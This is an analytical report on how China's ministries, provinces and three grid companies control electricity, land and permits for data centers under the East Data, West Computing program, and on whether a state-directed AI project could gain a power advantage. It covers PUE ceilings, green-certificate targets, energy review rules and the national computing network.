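# China's State-Directed Power Allocation and the East Data, West Computing Program

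## Who runs China's electricity system, and what a state AI project would need from it

East Data, West Computing is a program the Chinese government launched in 2022 to steer large data centers toward eight regions, which it calls national computing hubs. Several hubs are in western provinces with cheap land and plenty of wind and solar power, and the government wants to move suitable computing work there from the crowded east. The program has drawn attention abroad because artificial intelligence (AI) data centers now need very large amounts of electricity. A private company that wants to build a big one has to compete with other buyers for a site and a grid connection, while the Chinese state owns the grid and controls the supply of building land. Can a state with that control build AI faster than private companies can?

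### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which equipment draws electricity at a given moment, and its unit is the watt. A kilowatt is a thousand watts, a megawatt a million and a gigawatt a billion. Energy is power added up over time: a device that draws one kilowatt for one hour uses one kilowatt-hour (kWh). A year has 8,760 hours, so a data center that draws a steady gigawatt all year uses

1,000,000 kW × 8,760 h = 8.76 billion kWh.

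This is a small amount for China as a whole but a very large one for a city. *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid* (Zhao, Fan and Han, 2026), a cover story in the business magazine Caixin, puts national consumption in 2025 at more than 10 trillion kWh, so the example would use less than 0.1% of it. In Datong, an old coal center in the north, the entire computing industry used more than 6 billion kWh that year and already accounts for 26.2% of the load on the local grid. A single gigawatt campus would more than double the industry's consumption there. Wang Zesen, an engineer at a State Grid research institute, told Caixin that people discussing AI's growth tend to look at energy volume, whereas the grid operator's problem is instantaneous power.

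Power plants raise the same difficulty. Installed capacity is the most that plants can produce at one moment, while generation is what they produce over time. Wind and solar plants made up nearly 48% of China's installed capacity by March 2026, according to Zhao and colleagues. But they produced about 22% of its electricity in 2025, based on official shares in Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission & Distribution 2026 Comparisons* (2026), a legal guide by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. In May 2026 the state-owned generator Datang opened a 500-megawatt solar plant among the data centers of Zhongwei, in the western region of Ningxia, but the plant produces no electricity at night, when the servers are still running.

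A gigawatt is a plausible size for a Chinese campus. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), an entry in the research group's directory of data centers, estimates that the computing equipment at one site in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, draws 221 megawatts, and projects 700 megawatts by the third quarter of 2027. Epoch bases these figures partly on satellite images of the cooling equipment, and they exclude the electricity used for cooling and other overhead. Engineers express that overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data center's total electricity use divided by the use of its computing equipment. The Chinese government's *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, a 2024 action plan for greener data centers, sets a PUE ceiling of 1.2 for projects in the hubs. At that ratio, the Ulanqab campus would need about 840 megawatts from its suppliers in 2027.

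### Which part of the state controls what

No single body runs China's electricity system. The most powerful is the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning ministry. It issues the main market rules, sets the electricity prices the government still regulates, and approves power infrastructure above certain thresholds, according to Chambers. Of the two agencies under the NDRC, the National Energy Administration approves and licenses energy projects, supervises the industry from day to day, and is the national authority for grid scheduling, which means deciding which plants run and when. The other, the National Data Administration, created in 2023, coordinates data infrastructure. It was to take over many responsibilities from the internet regulator, according to The Star's *China launches new data agency as ambitions in AI and digital economy* (2023).

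The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, or industry ministry, is separate from the NDRC and has its own plans. It led the 2023 *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, which five other bodies also signed. A 2025 plan, *算力互联互通行动计划* ("Action Plan for Computing Interconnection"), aims to link most of the country's public computing capacity through common standards by 2028.

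These bodies' responsibilities overlap a good deal. The 2024 action plan puts the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) in charge of the energy efficiency of new data centers, but four bodies share responsibility for deciding where to put them. The same four issued the NDRC's *Action Plan for Promoting Two-Way Empowerment Between Artificial Intelligence and Energy* (2026). They addressed it to their counterparts in every province: the development commissions, energy bureaus, industry departments and data departments. Those departments answer to their provincial governments as well as to Beijing. The ministries want them to carry out computing-electricity coordination, the Chinese policy of planning and operating data centers and their power supply together. The annual government work report first called for it in 2026, according to *How AI, energy empower each other across China*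 (2026), an article by the state news agency Xinhua.

Provinces hold much of the practical control. The 2021 plan that created the hubs, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案* ("Implementation Plan for Computing Hubs"), has local governments decide the site, scale and energy use of each data center cluster, then send their proposals to the central ministries. It also has each province divide energy quotas among its clusters. Before construction, a large project must pass an energy conservation review, the official approval of its energy use. The 2024 plan directs local authorities to speed up these reviews for AI computing centers that belong to the national government's layout, and to secure their power supply. Of the rules described here, this comes closest to preferential treatment for a state AI effort, but it doesn't specify how much power local authorities must find or by when.

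State-owned and private companies generate China's electricity. Chambers lists five main generators under the central government (China Energy Investment, Huaneng, Datang, Huadian and China Three Gorges), as well as provincial state companies and private firms such as Jinko Power. Private and foreign investors may build power plants, and only nuclear plants must be under Chinese control.

Most electricity in China is sold on the market rather than allocated by state order. Market transactions covered 64% of consumption in 2025, and the government wants 70% by 2030. Large users such as data centers generally have to buy on the market, either directly or through a retail company. Their main alternative is direct green supply, a dedicated connection from a wind or solar plant. Households and farms still pay prices set by the government. Scheduling relies much more on direct orders, since power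 plants must raise or lower their output when the dispatch centers tell them to.

### Three grid companies

State Grid, the largest utility in the world, runs the power grid in most of the country. It has over 1.1 billion customers in 26 provincial-level regions that cover 88% of China's territory, according to China Daily's company profile, *State Grid Corporation of China (SGCC)*. China Southern Power Grid covers five southern provinces: Guangdong, Guangxi, Yunnan, Guizhou and Hainan, according to China Daily's *China Southern Power Grid (CSG)* (2019). Fortune's *China Southern Power Grid* (2026) reports that it supplies nearly 300 million people.

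Inner Mongolia is unusual in having two separate grids, described in the Chinese government's *内蒙古自治区电力体制改革综合试点方案* (2016), a reform plan for the region's electricity system. State Grid manages the eastern grid. The Inner Mongolia Power Group, owned by the regional government, manages the western grid, which covers eight prefecture-level areas and 720,000 square kilometers.

| Grid company | Owner | National computing hubs in its area |
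|---|---|---|
| State Grid | Central government | Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, Yangtze River Delta, Chengdu-Chongqing, Gansu, Ningxia |
| China Southern Power Grid | Mainly central government | Guizhou, Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area (the Guangdong part) |
| Inner Mongolia Power Group | Regional government | Inner Mongolia (the Horinger cluster) |

So three of the eight hubs have their main data center clusters outside State Grid's area. State Grid does serve eastern Inner Mongolia, but China Daily (2023) reported that the Horinger cluster, near the regional capital Hohhot, gets its electricity through the western grid, and Zhao and colleagues place Ulanqab on that grid too. An older official list of grid companies, *电网企业名单*, includes independent local utilities in Sichuan and Chongqing, so State Grid may not supply all of the Chengdu-Chongqing hub.

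Under *供电营业区划分及管理办法*, the national rules on supply areas, only one company may run the supply business in each area. A data center in Horinger can choose whom it buys electricity from, but it cannot choose State Grid's wires over Inner Mongolia Power's. Where a project touches both networks, the two companies have to coordinate. They met in Hohhot in January 2026 to coordinate the construction of one 1,000-kilovolt line, according to Global Transmission's *China advances 1,000 kV transmission projects in Inner Mongolia and Shandong* (2026). Such a meeting is routine and is not evidence of a dispute, but it shows that the two state-owned companies, which have different owners, remain separate parties.

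### Training and inference

A remote western site is more useful for some kinds of computing than for others. Training produces an AI model. Thousands of accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations, process a huge body of data for weeks or months and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a user's question.

Training can take place far from the model's eventual users, because no user is waiting for a reply and a few extra milliseconds of delay don't matter. But the accelerators constantly exchange intermediate results, which is a strong reason to put them close together. Training therefore needs a large block of power in one place.

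Inference tolerates less delay than training. The 2021 hub plan groups it with video calls and remote medicine, as work for which data should take no more than about 20 milliseconds to travel one way. The plan gives the western hubs priority for work that can wait, such as offline analysis and backup storage. Training fits that description well, although the plan predates the chatbot boom and does not mention training.

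Distance can still delay training, because the data has to reach the site first. An executive at a large computing provider told Caixin that sending a full training dataset from east to west over the network might take months, and that companies sometimes transport hard drives instead. The delay is more a nuisance than a barrier, since a company can reuse a dataset once it has arrived.

Zhao and colleagues also write that moving inference out of the east is "nearly impossible", which seems too strong. Their article reports a delay of 4.2 milliseconds between Ulanqab and Beijing, 300 kilometers away, and a chatbot usually takes seconds to finish an answer. Their argument about cost is harder to dismiss, because the long-distance data connection could cost more than the cheaper western electricity saves.

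Training and inference also load the grid differently. Zhao and colleagues note that inference peaks during the day, along with demand from offices and shops. Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* (2026) cites experts who recommend moving non-urgent computing to hours when renewable power is abundant. Some training work could be moved this way, but expensive chips would then sit idle for part of the day.

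A government that only wanted to build a leading model could put nearly all its computing into training and research, but companies with customers also need computing and power to run their models for users. Liu Liehong, the head of the National Data Administration, said that China's daily use of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, had passed 140 trillion by March 2026, more than a thousand times the level of early 2024. Companies also train models in the hubs. The owner of the Ulanqab campus says that it handles training work, and Epoch AI thinks the chips there may belong to ByteDance, the private company behind TikTok.

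### The argument for a state advantage

A state AI project here means a hypothetical government-directed effort to build the most capable AI models with publicly controlled computing capacity. The AI computing centers in the government's 2024 plan are sites that receive favorable treatment, not a single organization responsible for training a leading model.

If the government started such a project and chose Horinger for a gigawatt campus, the campus would need land, an approved energy conservation review, and a connection for the full gigawatt from Inner Mongolia Power. It would also need enough generation or storage to supply it every hour of the year, including windless nights. The government would also want to protect it from power cuts during shortages. The 2016 reform plan for Inner Mongolia in principle exempts only households, important public utilities and public-interest services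 from these cuts. Data centers are not on that list, so the campus would have to be added.

Many people think the advantage from meeting these needs would be large. Luo Zhiheng, chief economist at the brokerage Yuekai Securities, wrote in Caixin's *从大国基建到AI底座*, an August 2026 comparison of Chinese and American electricity, that whoever can get power more cheaply, quickly and reliably is more likely to gain the upper hand in AI. To get from there to a state project that outpaces everyone else takes four premises:

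1. The state can direct power to its project.

2. Power is what limits the project's rivals.

3. The project can get enough accelerators.

4. The project can turn computing capacity into leading models.

The conclusion depends on all four being true. If just the second were false, for instance, the project might still have all the electricity it could use, but that electricity would not give it an advantage over anyone.

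"Direct", in the first premise, must mean that the project gets dependable power at a chosen site, sooner or on better terms than an ordinary buyer would. Publishing a plan is not enough. Ministries, provinces, generators and three grid companies each hold part of the authority over the electricity system.

The second premise has two versions, because the project would compete with both private Chinese companies, such as ByteDance and Alibaba, and foreign companies, most of them American. Only the Chinese companies draw on the same grids as the project would. *Electric Grid Capacity and U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), the introduction to an interview by the National Committee on United States-China Relations (NCUSCR), gives the foreign version: China generates roughly twice as much electricity as the United States, where connection backlogs and equipment shortages limit how fast the grid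 can grow. Both versions hold only if a company with more electricity would build and run more computing.

Epoch AI measures computing capacity in equivalents of the H100, a chip by the American company Nvidia, and estimates that the 221 megawatts at Ulanqab support about 123,000 of them at a capital cost of $8.4 billion. At the same ratio, a project with a gigawatt of computing equipment would need about 557,000 H100-equivalents, at a cost of about $38 billion. In a weaker version of the third premise, the project makes do with worse chips and more electricity. Wang Yongzhen of the Beijing Institute of Technology told Caixin that China still lags in advanced chip manufacturing and software, but can compensate with a vast supply of cheap green power.

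The fourth premise concerns people and data rather than electricity. Even with a gigawatt of working accelerators, a government would need researchers who know how to train a leading model, good data, and managers who let the researchers work. The best Chinese models so far have come from companies, so the project would have to hire their staff, direct the companies themselves, or do without them.

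## How East Data, West Computing directs data centers to chosen sites

The Chinese government chose the eight hubs about nine months before it approved their construction. Its 2021 hub plan named all eight and used the phrase "East Data, West Computing". The NDRC and three other central bodies adopted the plan on May 24, 2021, according to a briefing by Liu (2021) for the Japanese bank Mizuho. Fan (2022), in *Four national computing hubs set to foster growth*, reported the approval of four hubs on February 17, 2022. By the end of that month, the government had approved all eight and planned ten data center clusters within them.

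### Eight hubs and ten clusters

A hub is a whole region, and a cluster is the smaller area inside it where the large data centers should go.

| Hub | Clusters | Main role in the 2021 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Serve users nearby |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta demonstration zone (near Shanghai); Wuhu | Serve users nearby |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area | Shaoguan | Serve users nearby |
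| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu (Chengdu); Chongqing | Serve users nearby |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Take non-urgent work from all of China |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Take non-urgent work from all of China |
| Gansu | Qingyang | Take non-urgent work from all of China |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Take non-urgent work from all of China |

The four hubs near large populations handle work that needs fast connections, such as remote medicine and the control of factory equipment. China Daily (2022) reported that planners also wanted data centers in these hubs to move gradually out of the biggest cities. Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia have plenty of renewable energy and suitable climates, so planners gave them work that can tolerate delays. Guizhou had been trying to attract data centers for years before the program existed.

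Places outside the hubs were to build moderately sized data centers for local needs. The Chinese government also allowed small data centers within cities for uses such as high-frequency trading and connected vehicles, where even a short delay matters.

The program's sites are less concentrated in western China than its name suggests. Six of the ten clusters belong to the four hubs near users, and two of those clusters, Zhangjiakou and Shaoguan, are within about 200 kilometers of Beijing and Guangzhou respectively. Chengdu and Chongqing are in western China, but the planners treated them as a center of demand. For many projects, following the program therefore means moving from an expensive city to a cheaper site a few hours away.

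### Why move data instead of electricity?

According to China Daily, NDRC official Sun Wei compared the program to two older national projects that carry water from south to north and electricity from west to east. Those projects move a resource to the people who need it, while East Data, West Computing moves the demand to the resource. Sun argued on the website of China's State Council that the west has the renewable energy to meet the east's computing needs.

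Some arithmetic shows why this can save energy. Qu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Moving bits instead of watts*, put the electricity needed to send data at about 0.06 kWh per gigabyte. Suppose a company wants to send 100 terabytes of training data, or 100,000 gigabytes, to a western campus:

100,000 GB × 0.06 kWh/GB = 6,000 kWh.

If the campus instead stays in the east and draws a steady gigawatt over a long line that loses 5% of the power (an assumed figure), the line loses about 50,000 kWh every hour. Sending the data west uses as much energy as the line would lose in about seven minutes. Sending a dataset a thousand times larger, such as one full of video, would use as much as the line loses in about five days, which is still little for a campus that runs for years.

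The energy case for moving backup storage west is weaker, even though planners wanted it to move early. Storing a file takes very little electricity, so sending it across the country can use more energy than the move saves. Cheap land is a better reason to move backups.

The 0.06 kWh figure is an average. Network equipment draws much of its power whether or not it is busy, so sending one extra gigabyte probably uses less. But energy is only part of the cost. Companies pay for the connection rather than the energy it uses, so Caixin's warning about connection costs still applies. The 2021 plan called for a new way of settling network charges within the hubs to lower long-distance fees.

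### A global test of the idea

*Moving bits instead of watts*, published in October 2026 by researchers at Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Tianjin University, applies the same reasoning worldwide. It examines whether companies could avoid long waits for grid connections by building data centers where energy is plentiful and sending the work there.

Qu and colleagues began with the locations of 12,445 existing data center clusters. They combined four International Energy Agency scenarios for growth to 2030 with nine climate-policy pathways to make 36 scenarios. They then estimated construction costs in more than 4,000 regions, accounting for energy, water, fiber connections and land. Their estimates deviated from published costs for 51 data center markets by 11.5% overall.

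Next, they had an optimization program choose sites. For each scenario it looked for the arrangement with the lowest value of

total annual cost + λ × capacity still waiting for a connection,

where λ is a penalty for each unit of capacity that stays offline. The model checks power supply hour by hour against local generation and more than 240,000 high-voltage lines. It also limits how far work can travel. For services with users waiting, the round trip must take no more than 100 milliseconds:

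0.010 ms/km × 1.2 × distance + 5 ms ≤ 100 ms.

The 1.2 accounts for cables that don't run straight, and the 5 milliseconds are for processing. Solving for distance gives about 7,900 kilometers, more than the width of China. Qu and colleagues assumed that 5% of computing, such as robot control, has to stay local. They let a quarter of AI work move with no limit on delay.

If countries only expanded their local energy systems, 10–15% of the world's data center capacity would still face connection delays in 2030. Moving the work instead could bring more than 95% of that delayed capacity online. It would also cut construction costs by 44–47% and carbon emissions by 38%, and avoid 34–67 gigawatts of new transmission capacity. The cost saving is large partly because the comparison is with data centers that build their own power plants near existing demand, which is expensive. In the slow-growth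 scenario, costs fall from $17.7 to $9.6 per watt of computing equipment. These costs exclude servers and accelerators, usually the largest expense in an AI data center.

The results mostly concern the United States and Europe, the source of nearly 90% of the relocated capacity. Canada, the Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula are the preferred destinations. About 90% of the capacity that China receives in the model gets its power from the public grid, while Nordic sites mostly rely on their own generation. Qu and colleagues attribute China's reliance on the grid to its recent expansion of power plants and transmission lines, which leaves utilities room to connect more data centers.

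That partly supports the view that China's grid has room for new data centers. The 90% figure describes how the data centers the model places in China get power, not how much of the world's capacity goes there. The model also bases future transmission lines partly on government plans, so some of China's spare grid capacity in 2030 depends on lines that still have to be finished.

The paper treats siting as one worldwide cost problem, so it does not test East Data, West Computing, which has to work through provinces and companies with their own interests. Qu and colleagues also left out data security, which would matter a great deal to any foreign company considering a Chinese site, and set no explicit limit on fiber network capacity. However, the results do not depend much on their assumptions about network latency. Halving the permitted round-trip time to 50 milliseconds raised the share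 of delayed capacity that stayed offline by only about 3%.

### Hub status and limits on building elsewhere

The 2021 plan offers incentives to build data centers in the program's hubs. The NDRC and the other ministries promised to help eligible projects inside the clusters get energy quotas, and to favor the hubs when placing internet exchange points and pilot projects. No rule requires a company that doesn't want a data center to build one in a hub.

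In late 2021 the government issued *贯彻落实碳达峰碳中和目标要求推动数据中心和5G等新型基础设施绿色高质量发展实施方案*, a plan for greener data centers and mobile networks. Under the plan, new large data centers should "in principle" go in the hub clusters, and local governments should in principle give no land or tax breaks to new data centers elsewhere. Areas where companies had filled less than half of the existing server racks should get no support for new large projects.

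In its 2024 action plan, the Chinese government promised to strengthen the "rigid constraint" of the program's layout, but it said only that new large data centers should give priority to the hub clusters. It also set a target for the hub regions to account for at least 60% of China's new computing capacity by the end of 2025. The plan attaches no specific penalty to missing that target. The NDRC, the industry ministry, the National Energy Administration and the National Data Administration share responsibility for these goals.

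In practice, much computing is outside the hubs. Datong, where the computing industry accounts for about a quarter of the local grid's load, is in Shanxi province, which is not part of any hub. Some of its data centers may predate the rule, so Datong alone doesn't prove that local officials ignored it. Xinjiang is not a hub either, yet China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) presents it alongside Inner Mongolia as a model of turning wind and solar power into computing. This suggests the central government is content to let data centers go to other places with plenty of energy. Its restrictions work mainly by making it harder for other localities to offer subsidies, and they depend on local officials to refuse projects that would bring in investment.

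### PUE ceilings

The rules on PUE are stricter because officials can apply them before construction starts. The late-2021 plan set a ceiling of 1.3 for new large data centers and aimed for an average below 1.25 in the hubs. In 2024 the government lowered these figures to 1.25 for new and expanded large data centers by the end of 2025, and to 1.2 for projects in the hubs.

A data center with 100 megawatts of computing equipment draws 150 megawatts in total at a PUE of 1.5, but 120 at 1.2. At a PUE of 1.2, 150 megawatts could run a quarter more equipment. Lowering PUE from 1.25 to 1.2 reduces total power use by only 4%.

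The NDRC leads enforcement, mainly through the energy conservation review. A project that can't show it will meet the PUE ceiling should not get approval to build, which makes the ceiling the program's most binding instrument. It is easier to enforce on a design than on a running data center, because a half-empty building can have a worse PUE than its designers predicted. The 2024 plan directs local authorities to inspect projects after approval and punish false claims about energy savings. It also proposes studying higher electricity prices for inefficient data centers.

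The ceilings affect where companies build as well as how, because cold air reduces the cost of cooling. China Daily reports that data centers in Inner Mongolia can rely on natural cooling for nearly ten months a year. Reaching 1.2 in Guangdong requires more expensive cooling equipment. However, a project inside a hub must meet a stricter ceiling than one outside it, which slightly reduces the advantage of hub status.

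PUE measures overhead, not how much useful work the chips do, so a data center full of old, slow accelerators can easily meet the ceiling. The government therefore also requires new data centers to buy servers that meet separate efficiency standards.

### The 80% green power target

By the end of 2025, new data centers in the hubs were to get more than 80% of their electricity from green sources. In March 2025 the Chinese government called for going beyond 80%. The way officials count green power greatly weakens these targets as a reason to build beside a wind or solar plant.

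Green certificates are the main way to count progress toward the 80% green electricity target. A renewable plant receives one certificate for every 1,000 kWh it produces, and a user can buy certificates without using the plant's electricity. A campus that draws a steady gigawatt all year could meet the target with about 7 million certificates a year. It could buy them from solar plants that ran at noon, use coal power at midnight, and report 80% green electricity. The target creates demand for renewable energy somewhere in China, but it doesn't ensure that a particular data center has clean power at a particular hour.

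The NDRC's *关于2025年可再生能源电力消纳责任权重及有关事项的通知* (2025), a notice on renewable energy shares issued with the National Energy Administration, set green power shares for several industries, including new data centers in the hubs. Officials would assess provinces on the results for aluminum smelting but only monitor the results for steel, cement, polysilicon and the new data centers, so there was no penalty in 2025 for missing the data center share.

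The energy conservation review partly enforces the target before a data center is built. Under the 2024 plan, reviewers must consider a project's goals and arrangements for renewable energy. A developer without such arrangements could have trouble getting approval, even if nobody penalizes the finished data center for missing the target.

Stricter rules took effect on August 1, 2026. Under Order No. 42, which the NDRC issued with three other ministries, companies in key energy-using industries must meet minimum shares of renewable energy. According to gmt8press' *For the first time, non-electric consumption will be included in the assessment* (2026), a translation of the official explanation, a company that misses its target has three months to buy certificates to cover the shortfall. After that, officials can summon its managers, name it publicly and enter the failure in its credit record.

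Xiao (2026), in *China issues renewables consumption rules set to fuel new growth cycle*, describes the order as a shift from voluntary incentives to mandatory rules. That may prove right, but the shift was incomplete for data centers when the order came out. Han (2026) reported in *可再生能源消费新规公布 8月1日起施行* that the National Energy Administration still had to settle with other regulators which industries to cover, what targets to set and how to assess them. Even under full enforcement, a company that missed its target could buy certificates to make up the shortfall and would not lose its power supply.

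### Latency targets

Latency is the delay before data reaches its destination. The 2021 plan set a one-way latency target of 20 milliseconds for the clusters and a target of 10 milliseconds for data centers inside cities. Both apply "in principle". The ministries called for a system to monitor the networks but named no body to enforce the targets and no penalty for exceeding them, so the targets are best understood as planning guidelines.

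Western hubs can plausibly meet the 20-millisecond latency target if the network is good enough. With the fiber speed and detour allowance that Qu and colleagues use, a signal covers about 3,300 kilometers in 20 milliseconds. Zhongwei is roughly 1,650 kilometers from Shanghai, so the signal needs about 10 milliseconds, though real connections take longer because of network equipment and indirect routes. The targets put more pressure on the telecommunications companies that build the routes than on the companies that choose the sites.

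### What changed in 2026

Until 2026 the program was mainly a policy for data centers, with energy as one consideration. The government has since made data centers part of energy planning as well. In March the annual work report called for computing-electricity coordination, and two plans for the 15th Five-Year Plan period (2026–2030) then took up the idea.

The first, in June, covers the whole energy system and includes electricity demand from AI for the first time, according to DIGITIMES's *China makes AI power a national priority in new five-year energy plan* (2026). The second, released on July 23, covers renewable energy. DIGITIMES's *China folds data centers into 15th Five-Year renewable energy plan* (2026) reports that the plan requires new data centers to be planned jointly with renewable power projects, which the 2024 action plan had only encouraged. If officials enforce this requirement,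 it could do more than the 80% target to put data centers near power plants, because companies can't meet it just by buying certificates.

The government also included computing in the Six Networks, its infrastructure program for 2026–2030, alongside electricity, telecommunications, water, logistics and underground pipes. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) dates the top-level decision to April 2026. The Straits Times' *Six Networks* (2026) reports that the brokerage China Securities expects the six networks to cost more than 26 trillion yuan, nearly 50% more than investment in the same sectors over the previous five years.

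That sum covers flood defenses and 770,000 kilometers of pipes as well as data centers, and the computing, power and communications networks should rely mainly on investment by companies. NDRC spokesperson Li Chao said in June that market forces would play a decisive role in building the computing network, while the NDRC would coordinate and give policy guidance, according to China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026).

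Official accounts now describe the program's geography as "8+10+3", meaning the eight hubs, the ten clusters and three newly added computing-electricity coordination zones. China Daily's September article does not name the zones or explain what special powers they have, so it is hard to tell how much they will affect a company choosing a site.

### The national computing network

The most ambitious part of the program is a national computing network. The government wants to link data centers across China so that customers can send work to whichever has spare capacity, much as a power grid draws on many power plants. After a late 2023 policy document, the government described the network as a system of regional, provincial and city platforms that would operate on market terms under government guidance.

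Much of the work happens at "interconnection nodes", which are online platforms rather than data centers. There is one national node, and others serve particular regions or industries. The Chinese government's construction plan for the nodes describes roughly this sequence:

1. A computing provider registers its capacity with a node, which assigns it a standard identifier.

2. The node connects to the provider's systems and shares information about the capacity with the national node.

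3. A customer searches for capacity that suits the job, and the node helps choose a route for the data.

4. The customer buys the computing time and sends the task through the node.

5. The node monitors the work while it runs.

In September 2026, the industry ministry announced that it had achieved coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Xinhua reports that builders have completed more than 70 data corridors between major hubs and other regions, and that the government has approved 17 regional nodes. The national marketplace has more than 10,000 business users and over 200 providers offering more than 2,000 computing products.

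These official figures describe a network that officials can monitor and customers can use to shop for computing. They omit the most important number, which is how much computing work moves between regions through the platform. A marketplace with 10,000 registered users could still handle only a small share of the country's computing. The interconnection is also unfinished. The Chinese government's goal for 2026, two years before its deadline for common standards, was to link only the leading providers' public computing resources.

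Central command would be a much bigger step because a ministry would need the authority to tell a data center which jobs to run and which to drop. None of the published plans discussed here gives a ministry that power over a private company's accelerators. The plans rely on registration, common standards and trading, and they concern public computing, not the machines that a company such as ByteDance reserves for its own models. Monitoring could help a state AI project find idle accelerators, but the project would still have to rent them unless the government used some other power to take them.

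Local plans follow the same pattern. Chongqing's government wants to be able to schedule 100,000 petaflops of AI computing by 2027 (a petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second). That capacity would equal a little under 5% of the 2,185,000 petaflops that Xinhua reported for all of China in June 2026. Chongqing also supports a computing base in Xinjiang, where companies would take part on market terms.

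Even a government with full authority would face a technical problem, because computing is less interchangeable than electricity. A kilowatt-hour is equally useful whichever plant it comes from, but a computing job needs its own data and software, and a program written for one company's accelerators may need a lot of rework before it runs well on another's. Spare capacity also tends to be scattered in small amounts, which don't suit training a large model. A hundred sites with 1,000 idle accelerators each could serve a great many chatbot users, but for training they would be a poor substitute for one site with 100,000.

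## How provincial governments allocate land, permits and cheap power, and why they overbuild

Central plans favor certain regions, but city and provincial officials sell the land, approve most projects' energy use and offer most of the discounts. The company VNET took two to three years to get from a scouting trip to a working data center at its campus in Ulanqab. Zhou Yiguang, a VNET executive, first visited the empty site in 2022, and the first phase was running by October 2024, according to People's Daily's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026), a report by Xinhua.

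The AI company DeepSeek hopes to build a much larger data center in the same city at a similar speed or faster. *DeepSeek Plans 1GW Data Center in Inner Mongolia, China* (Oladimeji, 2026) relays a July 2026 Bloomberg report that DeepSeek wants a one-gigawatt site partly running by the end of 2027 or early 2028.

### Land

VNET plans to use 1,100 mu of land, or about 73 hectares. The state owns all urban land in China, and city and county governments sell companies the right to use it, for up to 50 years for industrial use. Farmland belongs to village collectives, so the local government has to acquire it before selling those rights. The central government also limits how much farmland local governments may convert to building land, and a city that has used up its quota must ask its province for more. These quotas matter most in the crowded east, but Ulanqab may need them too. CNA's *China's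 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres* (2026) describes potato farms there giving way to data centers.

The price of the land hardly matters. Suppose VNET paid 500 yuan per square meter, which is probably too high for industrial land in a small northern city:

733,000 m² × 500 yuan/m² ≈ 367 million yuan, or about $55 million.

Epoch AI puts the capital cost of VNET's campus so far at $8.4 billion, so even free land would save less than 1%. Local governments can help more by getting a site ready early. Under Chinese government rules for Shaanxi province, leveling the ground and connecting water, electricity and temporary roads do not count as starting construction, so this work can go ahead before a project passes its energy conservation review.

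The Chinese government also wants eastern and western regions to pair up and try arrangements such as "exchanging data for land", but its 2024 action plan doesn't specify the terms.

### The energy conservation review

The Chinese government's current review rules for Inner Mongolia took effect in September 2025. They measure energy in tonnes of coal equivalent, which lets officials add up electricity, coal and gas. Larger projects go to higher levels of government for review.

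| Annual energy use (tonnes of coal equivalent) | Approximate steady load | Who reviews the project |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | Under 0.9 MW | Nobody; the developer files a declaration |
| 1,000–5,000 | 0.9–4.6 MW | County |
| 5,000–10,000 | 4.6–9.3 MW | City |
| 10,000 or more | 9.3 MW or more | Inner Mongolia's regional government |
| 500,000 or more, in key sectors | About 190 MW or more | NDRC |

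The loads in the table are conversions and do not appear in the rules. Most are based on the energy content of the electricity itself, equal to about 0.123 kilograms of coal per kilowatt-hour. The last row instead uses the roughly 0.3 kilograms that a power plant burns to produce a kilowatt-hour, because officials applying the NDRC's threshold use whichever method gives the higher total.

The city cannot approve large AI data centers. VNET's campus, with 221 megawatts of computing equipment, would already be large enough to go to the NDRC if data centers are among the key sectors, a list the regional rules leave to the NDRC. China Money Network's *China's Shift to Western AI Data Centers Signals Tech Boom* (2026) reports that large projects need national approval before construction.

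For a project that the region reviews, the process is roughly as follows:

1. The developer writes a report on the project's energy use, equipment and carbon emissions, and on how it would affect local energy targets.

2. The city's energy office adds a preliminary opinion and forwards the application.

3. The regional authority has 3 working days to ask for missing documents.

4. An outside organization has 7 working days to evaluate the report.

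5. The regional authority has 12 working days to approve or refuse the project, and can give itself 10 more in complicated cases.

That adds up to at most 32 working days, or a little over six weeks. The wait can be longer, because the evaluators' deadline excludes time the developer spends on revisions and the city has no deadline for its preliminary opinion. Even so, the review should be only a small part of the two to three years VNET needed.

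Even a good project can be delayed by its location. If a city falls badly behind on its energy and carbon targets, the regional authority can stop accepting applications from that city for as long as the authority thinks necessary. A data center might then have to wait because local factories burned too much coal. Energy limits also affect the east, where China Money Network reports that consumption quotas could slow data center growth in the Yangtze River Delta.

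Approval lapses if construction doesn't start within two years. Officials can order changes if a finished data center uses over 10% more energy than they approved, and they can shut down a project that never passed the review.

Under the rules, a government-funded AI project must pass review before it submits its feasibility study, while a company's project must pass only before construction starts. But projects that involve state secrets are exempt from the review, so the government could skip it by classifying its AI project, even in a city where other applications were on hold. This advantage would normally save only weeks or months and would not supply any electricity.

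### Grid connections and licenses

After passing the review, the developer still has to arrange a grid connection with Inner Mongolia Power, and the review rules set no deadline for that. If the nearby substations have no spare capacity, the data center has to wait for more. The Standard's *Surging AI computing demand reshapes China's data center landscape* reports that electricity supply has become a major bottleneck because each cabinet of AI servers draws much more power than a cabinet of older cloud servers.

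Ulanqab's government is trying to make this step easier by developing wind and solar power itself. It plans to supply an industrial park as a single unit and divide the electricity among the data centers inside. Chen Zhigang, a city planning official, told Xinhua that nearby land could hold about 10 gigawatts of wind and solar plants, which would generate more than 30 billion kWh a year if built. The city's computing industry used 4.3 billion kWh in 2025 and should use about 9 billion in 2026.

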